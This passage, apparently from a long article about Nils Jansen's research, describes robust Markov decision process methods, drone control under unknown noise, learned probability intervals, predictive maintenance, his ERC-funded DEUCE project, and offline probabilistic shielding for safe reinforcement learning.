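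The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states, so for larger models the team used a more compact encoding that does not list them. For fixed success values, finding the worst probabilities is a linear program, and every such program has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. The team inserted the dual into the encoding, which replaced infinitely many constraints with a manageable number. The earlier method ran out of memory on all the large models in this paper except the smallest spacecraft model, where it did slightly better than the new method.

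In the spacecraft example, a craft can follow any of 36 orbits and has to avoid other objects. Switching orbits and locating the objects succeed with a probability between 0.50 and 0.95. A policy without memory switched orbits 17 times, while one with five memory states switched four times and needed about half as many steps. When the team computed policies for fixed probabilities and applied them to the uncertain model, the probability of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points. Robust policies, which account for the uncertainty, took roughly ten times as long to compute.

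The paper also returns to the aircraft, this time with uncertainty about the intruder's behaviour. The intruder accelerates in a particular direction with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 in one version and between 0.2 and 0.8 in another. In the model with the wider interval, a policy made for the narrower interval kept a safe distance with a probability of 0.55, compared with at least 0.76 for a policy made for the wider interval.

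In both papers, the guarantee assumes that the true probabilities lie within the intervals. It also assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, because an interval for a possible transition must not include zero. On 25 January 2021, Radboud University published a press release about the two papers. Technology outlets such as *Innovation Origins*, *Computable* and *Bits & Chips* picked it up, as did *Communications of the ACM*.

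### Flying in unknown wind

A drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so an MDP can only approximate its movement. Turbulence also pushes it off course in ways that do not fit the bell curve engineers often assume. Badings, Abate, Parker, Stoelinga and colleagues showed in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) how to compute a controller with a guarantee when the distribution of the disturbances is unknown.

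The method has four steps:

1. It divides the space of positions and speeds into regions, each of which becomes a state of an MDP. An action aims for the centre of a region and is available only if the drone could get there from every point of its current region in the absence of noise.
2. It takes N samples of the noise from experiments or a simulator and counts how many would carry the drone into each region. Whether a sample lands in a given region is like the toss of a biased coin. The count therefore yields an interval for the probability, whatever the shape of the noise distribution.
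3. PRISM, which the team extended for this purpose, computes a robust policy for the resulting interval MDP.
4. If the worst-case probability of success is too low, the method doubles N and repeats steps 2 and 3. More samples produce narrower intervals.

In the main experiment, the drone had to reach a goal within 64 time steps without hitting an obstacle. The model had 25,515 regions and between 9 and 24 million transitions. Computing the available actions took about 15 minutes, and each round after that took between one and eight minutes. With 3,200 or more samples, the method guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.75 in strong turbulence. The controller chose a short, narrow route between the obstacles when there was little turbulence and a longer, safer one when turbulence was strong.

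For comparison, the team built an ordinary MDP that used the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. In 10,000 simulated flights for each sample size, the controllers from this model succeeded much less often than the model checker had predicted. The controllers from the interval model always met their guarantees, but these were low when there were few samples. One drawback of the robust approach is therefore that it needs more data to give high guarantees.

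Badings and colleagues also compared their method with StocHy, a tool that requires the exact noise distribution, on a building-heating problem. The results were similar, but StocHy took 45 minutes and the new method took between three and nine seconds. For some starting temperatures, the new method's guarantees were slightly more cautious.

The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, since an unlucky set of samples can produce an interval that misses the true value. It also requires independent samples and a noise distribution that does not change over time. The team has to know exactly how the drone would move without noise, and this movement must follow linear equations. If no sample lands in a region, the method assumes that the drone cannot get there, which is risky when there are few samples.

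The paper won a distinguished paper award at AAAI 2022, a leading AI conference that accepted 1,349 of 9,251 submissions. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the team's extended version, *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023). In a paper at AAAI 2023, Badings, Licio Romao, Abate and Jansen then studied systems whose equations of motion are also uncertain.

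### Learning the intervals

An agent that keeps collecting data can keep improving its intervals. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (NeurIPS 2022), Suilen, Simão, Parker and Jansen developed a method that can stop at any moment and return a robust policy for what it has learned so far.

The agent begins with very wide probability intervals, from 0.0001 to 0.9999. It explores optimistically, using the policy that would be best if all unknown probabilities were as favourable as possible. It then updates the intervals with what it observes and computes a new robust policy, which assumes the least favourable probabilities. The cycle repeats until someone stops it.

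The standard way to obtain an interval is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/γ)/(2N)) around the observed frequency, where N is the number of attempts and γ is the accepted probability of error. With γ = 0.01, the margin for a single probability is about 0.16 after 100 attempts and 0.016 after 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as much data.

The team's alternative treats each interval as if it came from earlier observations, for instance between 5 and 10 of them. Suppose the interval for success is [0.70, 0.80] and the agent succeeds in 15 of 20 new attempts. The frequency of 0.75 lies within the interval, so the method gives the old interval the weight of 10 observations. The new bounds are (10 · 0.70 + 15)/30 ≈ 0.73 and (10 · 0.80 + 15)/30 ≈ 0.77. If only 5 of the 20 attempts succeed, the data contradict the interval. The method then gives the old interval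 the weight of only 5 observations, and the new interval is [0.34, 0.36].

These intervals shrink much faster than Hoeffding's, whose margin after 20 attempts is still 0.36, but they have no stated confidence level. In the example with 5 successes, the new interval does not contain the observed frequency of 0.25. More data can correct a wrong interval, and the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit. The method's worst-case value is therefore a guarantee only if the current intervals contain the true probabilities.

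In experiments on six test environments, the new intervals led to an optimal policy soonest, although Hoeffding's did about as well in two of them. In one of these two, a chain of 30 states, a wrong action usually sends the agent back to the start. Both kinds of interval needed about 100 runs there to recover from early mistakes, while UCRL2, an established learning algorithm, needed more than 100,000. A method that used single estimates often overestimated how well its policy would perform. The three interval methods usually avoided this.

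Suilen and colleagues also swapped the probabilities in the chain during learning, so that the best action became the worst. Only their intervals led to an optimal policy both before and after the change. To make this possible, the team capped the weight of old observations, which slows learning when nothing changes. The method requires knowing which transitions are possible, and its guarantees apply to the finished policy. Exploration is optimistic and may reach the states that the policy should avoid, so it needs a simulator or a setting where failures do no harm.

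### PrimaVera: maintaining sewers

In June 2019, Jansen and Stoelinga received a grant from the Dutch National Research Agenda for PrimaVera, a predictive maintenance project coordinated by Stoelinga. Predictive maintenance aims to use data on the condition of equipment to repair it before it fails, but not needlessly early. PrimaVera also helped fund the work on uncertain POMDPs, drones and learned intervals.

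Zaharah Bukhsh joined the project as a postdoctoral researcher in March 2020. David Kerkkamp studied one of its applications, maintenance planning for a network of sewer pipes, for his master's thesis at the company Rolsch Assetmanagement. He treated the planning as a reinforcement learning problem. Because the pipes form a graph, he used a graph neural network, which combines information about each pipe with information about its neighbours. This helps the agent schedule repairs to nearby pipes together. Kerkkamp, Bukhsh, Yingqian Zhang and Jansen published the work at the ICAART conference in 2022, where it won the best student paper award.

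Maintenance planning also involves deciding when an inspection is worth its cost. Merlijn Krale, then a master's student, worked on this problem with Simão and Jansen in 2023. According to Jansen's group, the LAVA Lab, their method separates actions that change the world from measurements that only provide information. When choosing an action, it accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the current state but ignores state uncertainty when looking further ahead. This makes planning faster. A separate rule determines when the agent should measure rather than rely on its prediction.

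### From intervals to hidden models

For Katoen's 60th birthday in 2024, Suilen, Badings, Eline Bovy, Parker and Jansen wrote the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It covers older work by Nilim, El Ghaoui and others as well as the group's own papers on POMDPs and learning. It also cites the group's research on safe policy improvement, in which an agent must use only recorded data to reliably improve on the policy that produced them. Simão, Suilen and Jansen extended this approach to POMDPs in 2023 and found that it works if the agent has enough memory to infer how its environment behaves.

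Also in 2024, Bovy, Suilen, Junges and Jansen described robust POMDPs as games between the agent and an opponent who picks the probabilities. An opponent who must keep a sensor's unknown error rate constant is weaker than one who can change it at every step. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026), which cites both the survey and the IJCAI paper, also uses games, for goals about infinitely long behaviour. Later papers, including *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), build on the work on learned intervals.

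Intervals can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the wind blows all day from either the east or the west. If a drone's model has a separate interval for each street, the worst case may include an east wind in one street and a west wind in the next. A hidden-model POMDP avoids this by listing complete candidate models, one of which is true, though the agent doesn't know which. Jansen and his colleagues worked on such models in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025). Bovy, Caleb Probine and others, including Jansen, studied the closely related multi-environment POMDPs in a NeurIPS 2025 paper.

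The group has also changed how it computes policies. The 2020 papers relied on convex optimisation, whereas *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024; published at ECAI 2025) uses recurrent neural networks, which can remember earlier observations. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) connects deep learning with the finite-state controllers of the AAAI paper. Such controllers are useful for verification because a model checker can combine one with the POMDP and compute how well it performs. Jansen also co-authored a paper at AAMAS 2026 on POMDPs in which the agent's observations are images.

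## Bochum: the ERC grant, the chair and his public case for verified AI

In late 2022, while he was still an associate professor in Nijmegen, Jansen won a Starting Grant of 1.5 million euros from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funding body for basic research. VERSEN, the Dutch association for software engineering, announced the award on 15 December in *ERC Starting Grant for Nils Jansen* (2022). The project, "Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty" (DEUCE), aims to develop verification methods that work closely with reinforcement learning.

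### Three obstacles

The proposal gives three reasons why verification has so far been of limited use to learning agents, according to *Verification mechanisms for reinforcement learning*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

The first is size, because the number of states multiplies with every feature a model records. Ten features with ten possible values each already produce ten billion states. DEUCE's remedy is to learn abstractions, simplified models that keep only what matters for correctness. In the PAC-MAN experiments, Jansen and his colleagues had simplified the model by hand by leaving out the dots.

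The second obstacle is that verification methods for learning systems usually assume a list of separate states, whereas real positions and speeds vary continuously. The project therefore aims to build abstractions of continuous spaces from data, with formal guarantees. The drone controllers from Nijmegen are an early example, although they require movement that follows linear equations.

The third is that nobody knows a real environment exactly. The proposed remedy is models that express several kinds of uncertainty, as robust MDPs do, so that a guarantee still holds if the knowledge behind it is imprecise. These models are also meant to underlie the abstractions of continuous spaces. Together, the methods should keep an agent safe while it explores.

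Much of this continues the Nijmegen group's earlier work. CORDIS's publication list for *Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty* includes *Decision-making under uncertainty: beyond probabilities*, which Jansen wrote with Badings, Simão and Suilen.

The grant belongs to the ERC's 2022 call, but the university's web page has the heading *ERC Starting Grant 2023*, probably because the project began on 1 January 2023. CORDIS now lists a host institution in Bochum, so the grant moved with Jansen. A library record from the German research centre GSI, *DEUCE* (2023), gives 31 December 2027 as the end date. According to CORDIS, the first reporting period ran until 30 June 2025, halfway through those five years. The GSI record dates from February 2023, before the move, so it would not show a later extension.

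### One group at two universities

In November 2023, Jansen took over the new Chair of Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods at Ruhr University Bochum. A year later he was still hiring for it. The university's advertisement, *Postdoctoral Researcher Position (m,f,x) for 2 years within ERC Starting Grant* (2024), describes the chair's mission as making AI more trustworthy. Jansen gave his inaugural lecture, "Neurosymbolic Intelligent Learning Systems", on 23 October 2024, a few days after the advertisement appeared.

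Since September 2025 he has also held a professorship of Safe and Dependable Artificial Intelligence at Radboud University's Faculty of Science in Nijmegen. According to the university, his group aims to make AI more dependable where safety is critical and more robust when its knowledge of the environment is uncertain. The group also aims to use machine learning to make formal verification able to handle real-world problems.

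The two halves of the group meet at regular workshops with outside guests. Badings and Linus Heck attended the fifth, in July 2025, according to Ruhr University Bochum. Guests at the sixth included Milan Ceska of Brno University of Technology and his students Filip Macák and David Hudák. Heck and Macák are listed first on the 2026 paper that showed how the probabilistic shield of 2018 can fail, and Hudák is listed first on the paper on finite-state controllers that Jansen co-wrote. Katoen, Jansen's former supervisor, has given a guest lecture in Bochum on probability and programming.

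### The ELLIS fellowship

Jansen is a fellow of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of AI researchers founded in 2018. On 5 December 2024, ELLIS (2024) announced him as one of 161 new fellows and scholars, scholar being the junior rank, chosen from just over 200 applicants. Selection is stricter than that success rate of up to 80% suggests, because a director of an ELLIS site or research programme must nominate researchers before a committee of fellows assesses them.

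Under ELLIS's current *Guidelines for Evaluating Fellow and Scholar Nominations*, fellows from other countries and of other nationalities score each candidate from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding), and a successful candidate should reach at least 4 overall. New fellows normally have more than ten years of experience after the doctorate and, as a very rough guide, an h-index of at least 25 (25 papers with at least 25 citations each). Jansen was a few months short of ten years when ELLIS announced his fellowship. The 2024 announcement named scientific excellence as the only criterion, but the current guidelines also require work with an impact outside academia and existing ties to ELLIS researchers elsewhere.

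In May 2026 the ELLIS network approved a new unit for the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, according to the University of Bonn's *ELLIS Approves New AI Unit in NRW* (2026). Bochum's Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security (HGI) lists Jansen as one of the unit's Bochum members in its notice *Neue ELLIS Unit NRW stärkt KI-Spitzenforschung in Nordrhein-Westfalen*.

### A shield from recorded data

The shields from the Austin section need a model of the environment, and the agent normally learns by acting. Sometimes there is no reliable model, and trial and error would be too expensive or dangerous. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed record of what an earlier policy, called the baseline, did. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from such a record. DEUCE and a Radboud project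 called ORLEANS partly funded the work.

The paper starts from safe policy improvement, which the group had studied before. The aim is to find a new policy for which

Pr(performance of the new policy ≥ performance of the baseline − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the tolerated loss and δ is the accepted probability of error. A useful guarantee for an entirely new policy requires an unrealistic amount of data, so an established algorithm called SPIBB changes the baseline only where there are enough examples. If the data contain an action in a given state only a few times (at most three in most of the paper's experiments), SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability of choosing that action.

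Here, "safe" means only that the new policy is probably not much worse than the baseline, so if the baseline runs into danger in a rarely visited state, SPIBB copies the mistake. A shield would prevent this, but most earlier shields required full knowledge of every safety-relevant part of the MDP, which Galesloot and colleagues call "generally unrealistic to assume".

Their method has four steps:

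1. It counts how often each action led to each next state and turns the counts into probability intervals with Hoeffding's inequality. The result is an interval MDP.
2. An engineer specifies which states are unsafe and which are targets. For each action, a model checker computes the worst-case probability that the agent reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, provided that it makes the safest choices afterwards.
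3. The shield allows the action if this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.
4. The method removes the blocked actions from the baseline and shares their probability equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves this shielded baseline, choosing only among allowed actions.

For example, if a baseline picks three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield blocks the third, the shielded baseline picks the other two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

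The intervals must all be correct at once, so the method divides the accepted probability of error among them. In a model with 1,000 transitions and an accepted error probability of 10%, each interval may miss the true value with a probability of 0.0001. After 100 observations of an action, the margin is about 0.22, compared with 0.12 if there were only one interval.

Suppose θ is 0.2 and an action in this model led to a target in 95% of cases and to an unsafe state in the rest. After 100 observations, the worst-case probability of success is 0.95 − 0.22 = 0.73. This is below 0.8, so the shield blocks the action. After 1,000 observations with the same frequencies, the margin falls to 0.07 and the worst case rises to 0.88, so the shield allows the action. With little data, the shield therefore blocks actions that are in fact safe enough.

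### What the offline guarantee covers

The team proves that, with a probability of at least 90% in the experiments, the risk of every allowed action in the real environment is at most θ. The threshold is absolute, unlike the one from 2018. This shield still ignores risks that the agent has already taken, as the earlier probabilistic shields did. Galesloot and colleagues accept this to keep the computation manageable.

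The total risk can therefore be higher than θ. In the paper, a "θ-safe" policy is one that uses only allowed actions, even if its total risk exceeds θ.

Two further conditions are that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, though not how probable they are, and that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. If a state has none, the method allows the action that comes closest, along with any that are almost as good, and the theorem no longer applies. The guarantee that the new policy is an improvement is also now relative to the shielded baseline instead of the original one.

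### The experiments

The team tested the shield on SPIBB and on DUIPI, an algorithm that subtracts a penalty from the value of actions with uncertain outcomes. It used four simulated tasks:

| Task | Number of states | Accepted risk θ |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs: reach a goal and avoid five traps | 50 | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken: keep a boat close to a waterfall without going over | 26 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake: cross slippery ice with holes | 64 | 0.2 |
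| Pacman: cross a 7 × 7 maze with two ghosts | about 118,000 | 0.01 |

For the random MDPs, the paper's text gives 100 states, but its tables and appendix give 50. In each task the baseline mixed a sensible policy with random actions, and in Wet Chicken it was almost entirely random. The team ran every experiment 1,000 times with data sets of different sizes and reported the average reward and the average of the ten worst runs.

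The shielded algorithms generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones when data sets were small and usually about the same when they were large, so the shield did not prevent the algorithms from learning good policies. The difference was clearest in Pacman, where the ten worst runs with a shield were on average better than the average run without one, whatever the size of the data set.

In Frozen Lake, the shielded algorithms almost never produced a policy with a negative reward. With little data, they learned to avoid the holes but did not reach the goal. The random MDPs were harder because many actions there carry some risk of eventually ending in a trap. The shielded policies started with an average reward slightly below zero, which was still better than without a shield.

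These figures measure safety only indirectly. In all four tasks, only unsafe states give a negative reward, so a policy with a negative total must sometimes reach an unsafe state. But a policy can earn a positive reward on average and still reach unsafe states.

In some tasks the shielded baseline got worse as the data set grew, because the intervals became narrower, more actions met the fixed threshold, and the shield let through more of the baseline's poor choices. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen θ to suit small data sets, where the shield helps most, and had difficulty finding a value that works for all sizes. They also note that a shield based on the worst case may block an action with a high reward and only a small risk.

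For DEUCE, the paper makes progress on the third obstacle, uncertain knowledge. It does less about the other two, since all four models have finitely many states and the largest is tiny compared with the full PAC-MAN game. The team next plans to use shields computed from data for agents that learn by acting.

### His case for verified AI

In Ruhr University Bochum's *Inaugural lecture Nils Jansen*, Jansen says his personal goals are to increase trust in AI and to help Bochum and Germany become excellent places for AI research. He says autonomous systems can teach themselves how to behave in an unknown environment, but while they learn it is "completely unclear whether the system could endanger itself or its environment".

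On 15 January 2026 he gave a lecture in Dortmund. In the abstract, published in TU Dortmund's *Safe Learning Systems*, he asks why most autonomous systems do not use reinforcement learning yet, although it promises machines that find their way in unfamiliar surroundings with hardly any human help. He answers that "significant unsolved challenges" remain and names uncertainty as one of the most important. Uncertainty is one of three obstacles in the DEUCE proposal. Model size may be just as serious in practice, judging by how small the group's test models are.

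Both lectures present neurosymbolic AI as the way forward. It combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and models. In Jansen's words, formal methods provide "a rigorous and structured backbone" for the symbolic part. In his group's research, a neural network can learn a policy and a model checker then analyse a finite-state controller derived from it, or a shield can limit the actions the network may choose. A shield limits the damage that bad reasoning by the network can do, as far as the model it relies on is correct, but it does not make that reasoning more reliable.

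His claims for this approach are modest. The first report on DEUCE to the EU describes the project as an attempt to provide "one cornerstone of safe AI". The organisers of the Dortmund lecture, at the research centre for trustworthy data science RC Trust, use stronger wording. Their *AI Colloquium with Prof. Nils Jansen on safe learning systems* (2026) calls robustness and verification "no longer optional" and recommends the talk to policymakers concerned with regulation. Jansen's own abstracts are about technical problems. In them he mentions the military as one field where AI is spreading, but gives no opinion on that, on regulation or on catastrophic risks from AI.

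In the Dortmund abstract, Jansen also concedes that uncertainty gets in the way of rigorous methods such as model checking, which he uses himself. A model checker needs a description of the states and the possible steps between them, but reinforcement learning is most attractive where people know least about the environment. Jansen responds by representing this uncertainty in the model, and he lists robust MDPs, stochastic games and models with several possible environments. An engineer then has to know less in advance. In the offline paper, for instance, the probabilities come from data, but a person still has to specify the states, the possible transitions and what counts as unsafe.
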